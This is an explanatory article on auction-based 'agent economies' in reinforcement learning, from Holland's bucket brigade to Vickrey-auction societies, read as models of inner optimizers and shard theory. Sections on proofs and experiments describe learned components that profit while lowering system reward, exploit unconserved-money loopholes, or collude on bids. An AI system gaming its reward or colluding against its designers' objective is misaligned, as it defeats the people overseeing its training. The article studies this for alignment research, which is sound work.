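# Agent economies as models of competing inner optimizers and shard-like values

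## How a learner built from bidding programs works, and what it is being compared with

An agent economy, also called an auction-based learner, is a machine-learning system in which many small programs bid money for the right to choose the system's next action. The winning program pays for its turn, acts, keeps any reward the action brings, and then sells control to the next winner. Programs that take in more than they pay out survive and multiply, while the others run out of money and disappear. The money exists only as a number that the system stores for each program, or bidder. This number is the bidder's wealth, and a payment moves some of it to another bidder. Computer scientists have built such learners since the 1980s, at first for puzzles and mazes and lately for teams of language models.

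Two ideas from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, give researchers a reason to study agent economies. The first is a worry that training may produce an inner optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the training rewarded. The second, shard theory, holds that values form as many separate influences, each triggered by particular circumstances, which compete to steer behavior. Both ideas are hard to check in a neural network, where any competing parts are hidden among millions or billions of numerical weights. An agent economy has competing parts by design, and anyone can read what each one bid and earned. But most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which changes all of a network's weights in the direction that lowers one overall measure of error and doesn't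 closely resemble buying and selling.

### Reinforcement learning and the problem of credit

In reinforcement learning a program learns from rewards instead of from worked examples. At each moment it faces a state (where a robot stands in a maze, say), chooses an action (one step north) and receives a reward, a number that is very often zero. The action also brings about the next state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. The quantity that matters most for what follows is the Q-value, the total future reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterward. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition:

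Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The definition is recursive because the value of an action depends on the value of the best action in the next state. A learner that knew every Q-value would only have to pick the action with the highest one in each state.

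The learner starts out knowing none of them, and reward tends to come late. A chess player wins on the last move, but an earlier move may deserve the credit. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a system deserve credit or blame for an outcome. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, the computer scientist Holland (1985) describes the problem for systems of rules as deciding which early rules should get credit for "setting the stage" for later, openly successful ones, and traces it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on a checkers program. Holland's solution was to make the later rule pay the earlier one.

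### The auction cycle

The cleanest version of the scheme belongs to Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. Their system runs one auction after another, and each auction goes like this:

1. Every bidder examines the current state and names a bid. It simulates its own program on that state and returns a number, which one can read as an estimate of how much the resulting state would be worth. The bid is that number or the bidder's wealth, whichever is smaller.
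2. The highest bid wins control.
3. The winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
4. The winner carries out its actions, which change the state, and collects any reward that the task pays.
5. A new auction opens on the new state, and whoever wins it pays the bidder that has just acted.

The payment in step 3 is called the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass pails of water to a fire. The first winner of a run has no predecessor to pay, so in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) it pays "the house", which takes the money out of circulation.

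A bidder's profit on one turn is then easy to write down. In the notation of Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, it is

U = r + P_in − P_out

where r is the reward collected, P_in the price the next winner pays and P_out the price the bidder paid for its own turn. On the last turn nobody buys, so P_in is zero. Put this next to the definition of the Q-value and the resemblance is plain. What a bidder takes in is the immediate reward plus the next winning bid. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the (discounted) value of the best next action. If the next bid happens to equal that value, then the most a bidder can pay without expecting a loss is exactly the Q-value of its own action. Chang and colleagues credit Eric Baum with noticing this in 1996. It shows what the right bids would be, and leaves open whether the bidders ever arrive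 at them.

These systems also create and delete bidders, on a slower timescale than the auctions. In Baum and Durdanovic's economy, any bidder whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that capital and then takes a share of its profit, typically a tenth. Each bidder also pays a small tax on the computation it uses, and the system deletes a bidder when its wealth falls below the starting capital. Learning therefore happens both through the movement of money along a chain of actions and through turnover in the population. The contribution of each varies between systems. Qi and colleagues fix a bidder's bid when it enters, so prices change mainly as bidders come and go, whereas Chang and colleagues train each bidder to adjust its own bids.

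### Three bidders and a parcel

In an example with invented numbers, a robot has to fetch a key, open a door and lift a parcel. The task pays 100 when the parcel leaves the floor and nothing before then. Three bidders can each do one of these things. They all start with a wealth of 100 and bid 5 on the first attempt. For simplicity, there is no discount, tax or cost of acting.

| Attempt | Bidder | Wealth before | Pays | Receives from next winner | Reward | Wealth after |
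|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | Door | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | Parcel | 100 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 195 |
| 2 | Key | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | Door | 100 | 5 | 80 | 0 | 175 |
| 2 | Parcel | 195 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 215 |
| 3 | Key | 100 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 155 |
| 3 | Door | 175 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 195 |
| 3 | Parcel | 215 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 235 |

On the first attempt the parcel bidder makes 95 and the other two break even, although the parcel would have stayed where it was without them. A margin of 95 on an outlay of 5 leaves a lot of room for competition. Suppose a rival that can make the same lift offers 79, and the parcel bidder keeps its place by raising its bid to 80. That 80 goes to the door bidder, which on the second attempt earns 75 for the same act that earned it nothing before. The door bidder now has a large margin, so rivals push its bid up to 60,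 and on the third attempt that money reaches the key bidder. (If bids were frozen, the rivals would replace the incumbents, and prices would move in much the same way.) Each attempt brings in 100 from the task and pays 5 to the house, so the three bidders together gain 95 every time, and the payments between them only determine how it is divided.

Credit has traveled back one step per attempt. Holland found that this holds generally, with credit from a payoff needing on the order of n repetitions to reach a rule that acted n steps earlier. He thought this was less of a handicap than it looks, because a rule that stays active through a whole plan, such as "going home", can carry credit from the end of the plan to its beginning in one go. That shortcut requires several rules to be active together, which later designs with a single owner no longer allow.

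If competition continues, prices keep rising. Each of the three correct moves has a Q-value of 100, because good play afterward brings in 100, so in the limit all three bidders bid 100 and make no profit. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber's *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* reports a similar result in a small maze that paid 100 for reaching food. All the bids settled at 100, while the bidders' wealth still varied widely. A bidder's wealth therefore gives different information from its bid, and a richer bidder's next move isn't necessarily worth more.

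Suppose a harmful bidder wins the first auction with a bid of 6 and kicks the key under a cupboard. The door bidder can't use the resulting state and offers nothing for it, so this bidder loses 6 each time it does this. Holland works through a similar case, a "parasite" rule that sends the signal its successor responds to without bringing about the situation in which the successor can act. The parasite pays its bid, often gets nothing back, and eventually becomes too weak to compete.

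### From classifier systems to language models

Holland's own system was more complicated than the parcel example. Its bidders, which he called classifiers, are rules with a condition and an action, and they communicate by posting messages on a shared list. A rule's "strength" is both its wealth and the basis of its bid. A rule bids a small fixed fraction of its strength, scaled up if its condition is more specific. A rule that has just earned money automatically bids more, so prices can rise without a new rival. Several rules can win at once. Each winner splits its payment among the rules whose messages triggered it, and when the task pays out, every rule active at that moment gets an equal share.

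Baum and Durdanovic point out that this last provision lets a rule profit merely by being active when the reward arrives, even if what it does makes the system perform worse. Kwee and two colleagues, one of them Jürgen Schmidhuber, add that Holland's rules did not stop money from being created out of nothing. They say Schmidhuber fixed this in a 1987 diploma thesis, with systems in which total credit changes only through external reward and consumption. The general principle is conservation of money. Whatever one bidder pays, another receives, so new money enters only as system reward, which is the payment that the task makes to the system as a whole and that the designer wants to maximize.

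Two years later, Schmidhuber (1989) brought the bucket brigade to neural networks in *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks*, using connection strengths as the money. Units compete in small groups in which only one can be active at a time. An active unit's connections to the next winners lose a fraction of their weight, which goes to the connections that activated the unit, in proportion to what each contributed. Reward adds weight to the network, and some weight leaks out through the input units. Each unit needs only recent information from its neighbors. Schmidhuber thought it unlikely that this "neural bucket brigade" performs gradient descent on any sensible overall measure of error, and added that nobody had yet proved that the bucket brigade must work even in Holland's setting. Both remarks matter for anyone who hopes to apply lessons from markets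 to ordinary networks, because using weights as money does not by itself make an economy perform gradient descent.

The work that led to the parcel example began with Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. He called his system the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. New bidders could enter only if they could expect to do better than their direct competitors. The system's main addition was property rights. One bidder at a time owns the right to act and collect reward, and gives it up only by selling it. An owner can keep control by outbidding everybody else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, suggest charging the owner a small rent at every step to discourage it from holding on forever. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if everything has an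 owner, trade is voluntary, money is conserved and the bidders make only profitable deals, then a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the world pays to the system. They expect bidders that make bad deals to go broke. The argument is attractive, but it does little to explain how an economy full of half-trained bidders gets to that point.

Baum and Durdanovic tried several programming languages for the bidders. Hayek1 used simple rules similar to Holland's, and Hayek2 used an assembler-like code that they judged ineffective and unreadable. Hayek3 used nested expressions like those in the language Lisp, and it learned to solve almost all block-stacking puzzles with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Hayek4 used rules for rewriting strings of symbols.

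These economies could react only to their current input. Kwee and colleagues illustrate this with directions to a railway station that say to turn left at the first traffic light and right at the second. A traveler with no memory cannot follow them if the two lights look alike. In 2001 the researchers gave Hayek4 a one-bit memory register that some bidders could write to and others could read, and it learned to tell apart two identical-looking places in a maze.

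Little work followed for a long time, until Chang and colleagues returned to the subject with modern reinforcement learning. They replaced the ordinary auction with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. They proved that the best policy for the whole system coincides with a Nash equilibrium among the bidders, where no bidder gains by changing its bid alone. In 2026 two groups rebuilt the scheme around language models. Qi and colleagues built each bidder from a pair of written instructions to one shared, frozen model, while Gemp and colleagues attached a small trained bidding network to each of several frozen models.

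### The two things on the other side of the comparison

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A system can do well at a task without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Training by gradient descent is an optimizer, and if it produces a network that also performs a search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer (here, an inner optimizer). The network's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. For example, a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or of reaching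 red things, and nobody will see the difference until a maze has blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network, running a certain kind of algorithm, and warn against reading it as a name for a subagent inside the network.

A shard is by definition part of a larger system. It is a learned influence on decisions that past reinforcement has strengthened and that becomes active in certain contexts. The theory comes from *Shard Theory*, a series of essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) on the forum LessWrong, and it began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision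 to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, an influence in favor of friendship forms. Shard theorists say that active shards "bid" for plans, which is part of why shards are compared to agent economies. But a shard need not plan or search for anything; it may be close to a reflex. LawrenceC, who set out the theory's main claims in December 2022 and sympathized with many of them, found no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in a given system.

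How much an agent economy can teach about inner optimizers or shard-like values depends first on what a bidder is. In Holland's system, a bidder is a condition, an action and a number. In Baum and Durdanovic's, it simulates its own program before naming a price, and in Gemp and colleagues', it can call a language model. The same description is unlikely to fit all three. Anyone who calls bidders inner optimizers has to identify a search and an objective inside them. That their profits tend to rise is not enough evidence, just as the bottle cap's success at holding water in doesn't make it an optimizer.

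The other question is whether a bidder's profit tracks the system reward. In the parcel example it does, because every coin the key and door bidders earn ultimately comes from a lifted parcel. But although the designer wants parcels lifted, selection preserves any bidder that makes a profit. Drift occurs when that profit comes from actions that leave the system reward unchanged or lower it. Holland's equal shares left an obvious opening for drift, and each later change to the payment rules was at least partly an attempt to close such an opening.

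## Proofs about when profit-seeking bidders maximize the system's reward

### The entry argument

Baum and Durdanovic gave the oldest argument that profit tracks the system's reward. Money is conserved, so a newcomer's profit must come either from extra reward or from another bidder's loss. Ownership and voluntary trade are meant to rule out such losses, because a newcomer can't pick up reward that belongs to nobody and no bidder has to accept a deal that makes it poorer. If bidders are rational, meaning only that they choose profitable trades, the newcomer's profit must then come from extra reward.

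The entry argument, as stated, has a gap. On the first attempt in the parcel example, the parcel bidder paid 5 for its turn and made 95. A rival that could make the same lift could have bid 6 and made 94, and the task would still have paid 100. The incumbent would have lost its profit without agreeing to anything. The argument does hold if incumbents bid up to the full value of a turn, because a newcomer can then outbid them at a profit only if its own turn is worth more. Baum had this comparison in mind in 1996 when he measured newcomers against their direct competitors. But a turn's value depends partly on what the next bidder will pay. A newcomer that sells to a buyer with inflated estimates makes money without adding anything, at least until that buyer goes broke. The entry argument therefore holds only if prices are already roughly right.

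The abstract of Baum's 1998 essay *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*, reposted by the reading group Emergent Epistemology Salon in 2007, describes a formal result "analogous to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics". Under that theorem, no participant in a competitive market at equilibrium can be made better off without making another worse off. Baum's result covers rational bidders, including those with limited computing power. The bidders in his own systems are not rational in this sense because they start with little knowledge. Baum conjectures that economies of such bidders can learn in a feasible time, and supports this with two working programs.

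According to Baum and Durdanovic, if one of the conditions fails, a bidder can earn money while harming the system, even when all the other bidders maximize their profits. In runs where their economy did not conserve money, it learned to exploit every loophole.

### Why a second-price auction gives the right bids

Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that any earlier rule for updating bids maximized the system's reward. Their own proof starts with Proposition 5.1, which formalizes Baum's observation that if every bidder bids the Q-value of its own action, the auction always picks the best action. The designer then has to make bidding the Q-value the best strategy for each bidder.

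In a Vickrey auction, a bidder that knows what a turn is worth to it does best by bidding that amount. Suppose a turn is worth 10 to some bidder. If it wins, it pays the highest rival bid, which it can't influence, so its own bid decides only whether it wins. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins the turn and a profit of 3, while a bid of 6 loses both. If the highest rival bid is 12, the bidder can win only by paying 12 for something worth 10. A bid of 10 does as well as possible in both cases, and the bidder doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do. Economists call such a strategy dominant. Theorem 5.2 applies this to the learner by showing that if each bidder values a turn at the Q-value of its action, then bidding that value is its only dominant strategy, and the system as a whole behaves optimally.

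Nobody can hand the bidders their Q-values, though, since finding them is the whole problem. Chang and colleagues let the next auction supply the valuation instead. The winner's profit (its "utility" in the paper) becomes

U = r + γ · (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this auction)

and losers get zero. The first two terms are the winner's revenue. Because revenue now depends on later bids, the guarantee gets weaker. If the next bidders will offer 50 for a state that is really worth 10, then a bidder that can produce this state does best to bid 50. No single bid is best whatever the others do.

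Proposition 5.3, which states that bidding Q-values is a Nash equilibrium, still holds. If every other bidder bids its Q-value at every step, the winner's revenue equals its own Q-value. In a Vickrey auction, a bidder's best bid is the revenue it would get from winning, which here is its Q-value.

For tasks with a fixed last step, the paper proves the stronger result that bidding Q-values is the only equilibrium left after discarding dominated bids turn by turn, starting from the last. Nothing is resold on the last turn, so revenue is just the reward, and truthful bidding is dominant. Discarding all other bids for that turn fixes the resale price for the turn before, so truthful bidding is dominant there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier turn.

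Chang and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium for the finished system, although the paper's introduction and their summary for a general audience both claim a dominant-strategy equilibrium. The difference matters for learning because a bidder can find a dominant strategy while ignoring everyone else, whereas a Nash equilibrium bid is optimal only if the other bidders have found theirs, and all of them are learning at once.

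### Market bubbles and clones

Under the profit formula, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so no one pays the difference. A bidder whose closest rival bids 10 can bid 1,000 and still pay 10, while the previous winner receives 1,000. Bidders one step earlier will then compete to produce that state, at prices unrelated to any reward. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

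An obvious fix is to give the seller only what the buyer pays. This rule conserves credit, but it can underpay a bidder whose action leads to more reward later. Suppose that A and B compete for the first turn. If B acts, it earns 6 immediately and the run ends. If A acts, it earns nothing itself but leads to a state where a third bidder, C, can earn 10. Rewards are not discounted, so the system does best when A acts first and then C.

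If C has no rival, the second-highest bid in its auction is 0, so C pays A nothing. A turn is then worth nothing to A, so B wins with a bid of 6 and the system gets 6. If C has a clone, a second bidder with the same ability, both bid 10 and the winner pays A 10. A can then bid 10 for the first turn and beat B, and the system gets 10.

| Payment to A | C's rival | B earns | C bids | C pays | A receives | First turn goes to | System reward |
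|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What C pays | none | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | B | 6 |
| What C pays | clone | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | A | 10 |
| C's full bid | none | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | A | 10 |
| C's full bid | none | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | A | 10 |

The last two rows use the original formula, under which A collects C's full bid although C pays nothing. This happens to give the right result when B earns 6. In the bottom row, B could have earned 50, but the system takes 10 instead because C can bid 1,000 without paying it.

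The main theorem of Chang and colleagues (5.5) concerns a "cloned Vickrey society", in which at least two bidders can perform each action. Bidding Q-values remains a Nash equilibrium in this society. Clones have the same Q-value, so in that equilibrium they bid the same amount. The second-highest bid then equals the highest, the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, and the system conserves money without a special rule.

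The competition that sets the prices right also removes the profits. C takes in 10 and pays 10. A pays only B's bid of 6 and keeps 4 if it has no clone, but pays 10 and keeps nothing if it has one. When every bidder has a clone, every winner at this equilibrium makes zero profit. This helps prevent drift, because a bidder whose action is worse than the best one available would have to pay more for its turn than the turn brings in. It does less for stability, because a cloned bidder earns nothing and so would lose nothing if it stopped bidding. And where bidders pay for their offspring out of accumulated wealth, as in Baum and Durdanovic's economy, zero profit leaves successful bidders with little to spend on reproduction.

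The theorem also allows other equilibria. In the paper's example, a turn is worth 1 to the first bidder and 2 to the second, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first bidder wins and pays nothing, so it has no reason to change its bid. The second would have to pay 100 to win a turn worth 2. Chang and colleagues expect clones to prevent this by putting pressure on a bidder that overbids. Strictly speaking, clones don't remove the bad equilibrium. With two bidders of each kind, if one that values the turn at 1 bids 100 and the other three bid 0, there is still no bidder that would gain by changing its bid.

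But in the experiments, the two clones in each pair shared one bidding network. If one bid about 100, its twin would too, and the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1, so the pair would soon learn to bid less. Giving each clone its own network made little difference to the system's performance. So there is some evidence that learning steers away from the bad equilibria, but no proof that it must.

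### Tests on small tasks

In these experiments, each bidder is a small neural network that turns a state into a probability distribution over bids and draws a bid from it. Chang and colleagues trained each network with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to raise its own profit.

The simplest task has one state and four actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are also the correct bids. The researchers left some bidders out of each round at random, to give every bidder a chance to win. They compared the cloned Vickrey society with a first-price auction, a Vickrey auction without clones, and bidders that received the reward and paid nothing. The cloned society came closest to the correct bids and chose actions best. Without clones, the Vickrey auction's bids were more spread out, because a bidder that wins by a wide margin has little reason to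 bid its exact value.

A longer task tests whether value spreads from the reward back to earlier states. The system starts at the left end of a chain of six states and gets a reward of 0.8 if it reaches the right end within 20 steps. The researchers compared the credit-conserving rule, the bucket brigade (winners pay their full bid), and the original Vickrey formula, each with and without clones. None of the economies without clones found the best policy. Under the credit-conserving rule, their bids fell to nearly 0, which is the A-and-C problem repeated at every link of the chain. With clones, the same rule produced the bids closest to the true Q-values and the fastest learning.

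The original formula produced bubbles even with clones, and bidders that moved left outbid those that moved right. Theorem 5.5 doesn't rule this out, because clones conserve money only if their bids are equal, and bids drawn at random from the same distribution seldom are. Every sale then creates a little money, so a detour with more sales can pay better than the direct route. In practice, good results required both the clones and the credit-conserving rule.

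A third task shows most clearly how a bidder can profit while reducing the system's reward. The best policy alternates between two states and collects 0.5 at each step. In one of the states, a bidder can stay put for 0.3. Without clones and under the credit-conserving rule, the bidder that moves on bids 0.5, because it expects 0.5 now and nothing from resale. The only other bidder at its destination would lead the system into a permanent penalty and so bids 0. The bidder that stays put expects 0.3 now plus 0.5 from reselling to itself, so it bids about 0.8 and wins forever. It earns 0.3 a step, while the system collects 0.2 a step less than under the best policy.

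This case meets all of Baum and Durdanovic's conditions about ownership, voluntary trade and conserved money, but it lacks the necessary second buyer at the other state. When the researchers added clones, the system learned a better policy.

The researchers tested transfer in a small simulated building with two rooms. The bidders controlled three pretrained skills: opening a red door, walking to a green square and walking to a blue square. At first only the green square gave a reward, and then the researchers switched the reward to the blue one. The cloned society learned the first task with less experience than a single network choosing among the same three skills, and it adapted to the switch much faster. A network that had to choose individual movements never solved even the first task.

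Chang and colleagues suggest that local payments let most bidders stay the same when the task changes. They found that fewer of the society's weights changed during transfer, and that the changes were smaller. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right given that it comes from one task and three random seeds.

In the last experiment, the bidders transform images of handwritten digits. Each digit has been rotated 60 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise and shifted in one of four directions. Each of the six kinds of bidder can apply one rotation or shift, and the system gets a reward of 1 if a ready-made classifier then recognizes the digit. The cloned society reached an average reward of 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Here too the bidders' skills were fixed in advance. The system learned when to use each skill, and the theorem doesn't cover more than that.

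### Auctions without resale

In all of these systems, resale connects a bidder to rewards that it doesn't collect itself. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) studies an auction without resale. Each bidder has its own objective, such as delivering food to one particular cat in a shelter, and the system's reward is the sum of the rewards for all objectives. The highest bidder controls the robot for a set number of steps and pays a penalty proportional to its bid, but the payment doesn't go to any other bidder.

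A bidder's gain from control is what it gets if it acts minus the least it would get if another bidder acted. The main result is that if one bidder's gain exceeds every other bidder's by a small margin, and the cap on bids is high enough, that bidder wins in any equilibrium without randomized bids. If the penalty also applies to losers, and there are at least three bidders with no ties for the largest or second-largest gain, every equilibrium involves randomized bids. In that case, if the two largest gains are 10 and 6, the bidder with the larger gain wins 70 percent of the time.

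Shabadi and Mallik note that this doesn't automatically give the best total. Suppose going left is worth 10 to one bidder and going right is worth 6 to each of two others. The first bidder wins because it has the most to gain, so the system gets 10 instead of 12. All the bids are accurate, but the two bidders that would gain from going right can't combine theirs.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also has no resale, but all its bidders work for the same reward, and the proof doesn't assume that any of them is rational. The learner faces an endless series of separate decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Its bidders are hypotheses, which can be any programs from a chosen class, however bad. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

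The paper calls a learner a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements. First, in the long run, its estimates of its reward must not exceed on average the reward it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the learner estimates, the learner may keep rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis repeatedly and the rewards have fallen short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

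An auction produces such a learner. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test, but the average amount handed out per round shrinks to zero.

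Suppose hypothesis 1 promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5, while hypothesis 2 promises and delivers 0.6. After a few rounds, hypothesis 2 has saved 0.6. From then on, hypothesis 1 has to pay at least 0.6 to win, so it loses at least 0.1 each time. Its allowance over a million rounds is about 14. Even with some lucky early winnings, that pays for fewer than 200 wins, and hypothesis 2 makes all the other decisions.

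The general proof tracks money in the same way. No hypothesis can go into debt, so winning bids can exceed rewards in total by at most the total allowance, which goes to zero when averaged over rounds. If a rejected hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, it must lack the money to bid that much, so it has spent its ever-growing allowance on earlier bids that exceeded the rewards it received.

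Oesterheld and colleagues derive guarantees about reward from the two requirements. If an efficient program can always identify an option with at least a certain reward, the learner's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. If no efficient program can predict the rewards of an option, the learner's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those rewards. In one example, the learner chooses between a known reward and a reward equal to a digit far into the binary expansion of π. If such digits are unpredictable in practice, the learner learns to choose the digit when the known reward is below one half and the known reward when it is above one half.

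Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh regard the result as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, roughly the claim that no trader can reliably beat the market. It also gives a proof to support Baum and Durdanovic's expectation that bidders that make bad deals go broke. But the proof covers only separate decisions. The learner pursues the reward for the current decision and ignores effects on later ones. A winner's payment also doesn't go to the bidder before it, so the key bidder in the parcel example would never earn anything. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in passing that an auction for combinations of decisions could do better. Their guarantees also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the learner takes to get there.

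### What the proofs assume and leave open

No one has proved that bidders learning from their own profits will reach the equilibrium in Theorem 5.5. Chang and colleagues list the learning dynamics as an open problem and point out that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even for two-player games. Richard Sutton's 1988 convergence proof covers a learning method that resembles the bucket brigade, but it leaves out the competition between bidders, which is the difficult part.

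Better reasoning doesn't determine which equilibrium the bidders reach either, because many outcomes are compatible with the same standard of rationality. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their boundedly rational learners, playing against each other, can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Those outcomes include mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the standard prediction is that both players defect.

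Cooperation between bidders can be bad for the designer, because clones help only if they compete. If C and its clone both held their bids at 4, A would receive 4, B would win the first turn with 6, and the outcome would be the same as without the clone. C and its clone would gain nothing from this, because they would never get a turn. But if they held their bids at 7, A would still beat B, the system would still get 10, and the pair would keep 3 that they would have lost by competing.

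*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which separate learning programs set prices in a repeated market game. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that undercut the rest. Because the programs were sellers in a market rather than bidders in an auction for control, the experiment shows only that learners can find such arrangements unaided. The bidders in Chang and colleagues' experiments maximize the profit from one turn at a time, so they have little scope for threats. Bidders that plan beyond one sale would have more scope for them, and Theorem 5.5 doesn't cover such bidders.

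The theorem also assumes a fixed set of bidders. Its policy is optimal only among the actions those bidders can perform, and each of those actions must have a clone. Qi and colleagues give an argument that covers a changing population. In their economy, a bidder whose fixed bid exceeds what its turns bring in eventually goes bankrupt. One that bids too little makes a profit and so tends to produce mutated offspring, which bid slightly more and win the turns it would have won. In recurring situations, entry therefore raises the winning bid until it is just below the value of the turn, with a gap no larger than the most a newcomer can add to the price. However, that value is what the current market will pay, so accurate prices won't reveal a better action that no bidder can perform.

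Finally, Chang and colleagues' proof assumes that every bidder sees the complete state. If two states look the same to a bidder but its action has a different Q-value in each, no single bid can equal both. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh define their markets for partly hidden states and let bidders leave messages for one another as a form of memory. They argue that in equilibrium a bidder has an incentive to bid the value of the state, but they don't prove that the resulting behavior is optimal. Qi and colleagues concede that each bid in their economy averages over all the cases in which the bidder wins, so a bidder can overpay in some and underpay in others while its wealth stays steady.

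## Experiments with economies of simple rules and programs

Nobody has proved that partly trained bidders find the right prices, so the case for agent economies rests largely on experiments. Baum and Durdanovic ran the most ambitious early ones. Their Hayek3 system evolved small programs to solve puzzles that give a reward only at the end. They also described what happened when they broke the economy's rules, sometimes on purpose and sometimes through programming errors.

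### Copying a stack of blocks

The main task, called Blocks World, has four stacks of colored blocks. The first stack is a template of n blocks that the learner can't touch. The other three hold another n blocks in the same colors, in random order. The learner must move one block at a time among these three stacks until the second stack matches the template, then declare that it is done. The reward is n for a correct declaration and zero for a wrong one or for exceeding the move limit, which is two and a half times the number of moves needed by the best algorithm known to the researchers. Every problem is new, so memorizing solutions doesn't help. With three colors, there are 3²⁰⁰ possible templates 200 blocks high.

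Training began with a single hand-written agent called Seed, which never bid and only produced random programs. At first these programs could multiply for free, but once one of them had earned a reward, only a parent with money could create a new one. The problems started at one block, and their typical size went up by one when the economy solved more than 75 percent of problems at the current size and more than 30 percent at the next.

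In the best run, Hayek3 solved almost 90 percent of problems with 200 blocks and three colors. Hundreds of bidders acted one after another, each making tens of moves, and the task paid nothing until the last one finished. Training took about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium 2, after which the system solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds. Runs with ten or twenty colors needed up to 3,000 bidders and reached problems with about 50 blocks.

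Baum and Durdanovic compare this with competing methods that stopped at eight blocks, but the conditions differed. Both the 200-block run and the eight-block result, which came from a neural network trained to estimate future reward, used a built-in function called NumCorrect. It counts how many blocks, from the bottom up, already match the template. The network worked on an easier version of the task, in which the researchers' software, rather than the learner, signaled when a problem was solved. However, the network needed an input of fixed size, so it received only the top five blocks of each stack. Without NumCorrect, the network reached four blocks and Hayek3 about 50. Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs and has no market, solved at most 80 percent of four-block problems and 30 percent of five-block ones, also on the easier version.

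The gap is large with or without the hint. But the researchers ran most of the competing methods themselves, and readers have to trust that they tuned the network as thoroughly as they did the economy.

In the runs without NumCorrect, bidders evolved a rough substitute that left out a check for empty positions. Going from the substitute to the exact function takes one large mutation, which rarely happens. The researchers then added an instruction that picks one of two pieces of code at random. A program that contained both the old code and the improved code earned an intermediate amount, so selection could reach the improvement in two smaller steps. With this instruction, the economy consistently found the exact function. It also ran perhaps a hundred times slower, because a long loop had replaced a built-in instruction, and after a week it consistently solved only 20-block problems.

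### Cleaners, stackers and closers

A trained economy contained a thousand or more bidders, and nearly all of them set their bids by roughly the same formula:

bid ≈ A × NumCorrect + B

NumCorrect is counted in the state that the bidder's own moves would produce, and A and B are close to constant for each bidder. Baum and Durdanovic named the three kinds of bidder that emerged. A few "cleaners" take blocks off the second stack and have a positive B. The great majority are "stackers", which shuffle blocks between the other stacks, put several on the second one, and have a small or negative B. "Closers" declare that the job is done and have a slightly higher B than the stackers.

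At the start of a problem, the second stack usually has a wrong block near the bottom. NumCorrect is then low whatever any agent does, so all bids are low and a cleaner wins because its B is higher. After a few auctions, the wrong blocks are gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 1 for all agents, B is 0 for stackers and 0.5 for closers, and six blocks are correct. A stacker whose moves would bring the count to eight bids 8, another that would bring it to seven bids 7, and a closer bids 6.5, so the stacker that makes the most progress wins. When the copy is complete, every stacker's moves would spoil it, so the closer has the highest bid.

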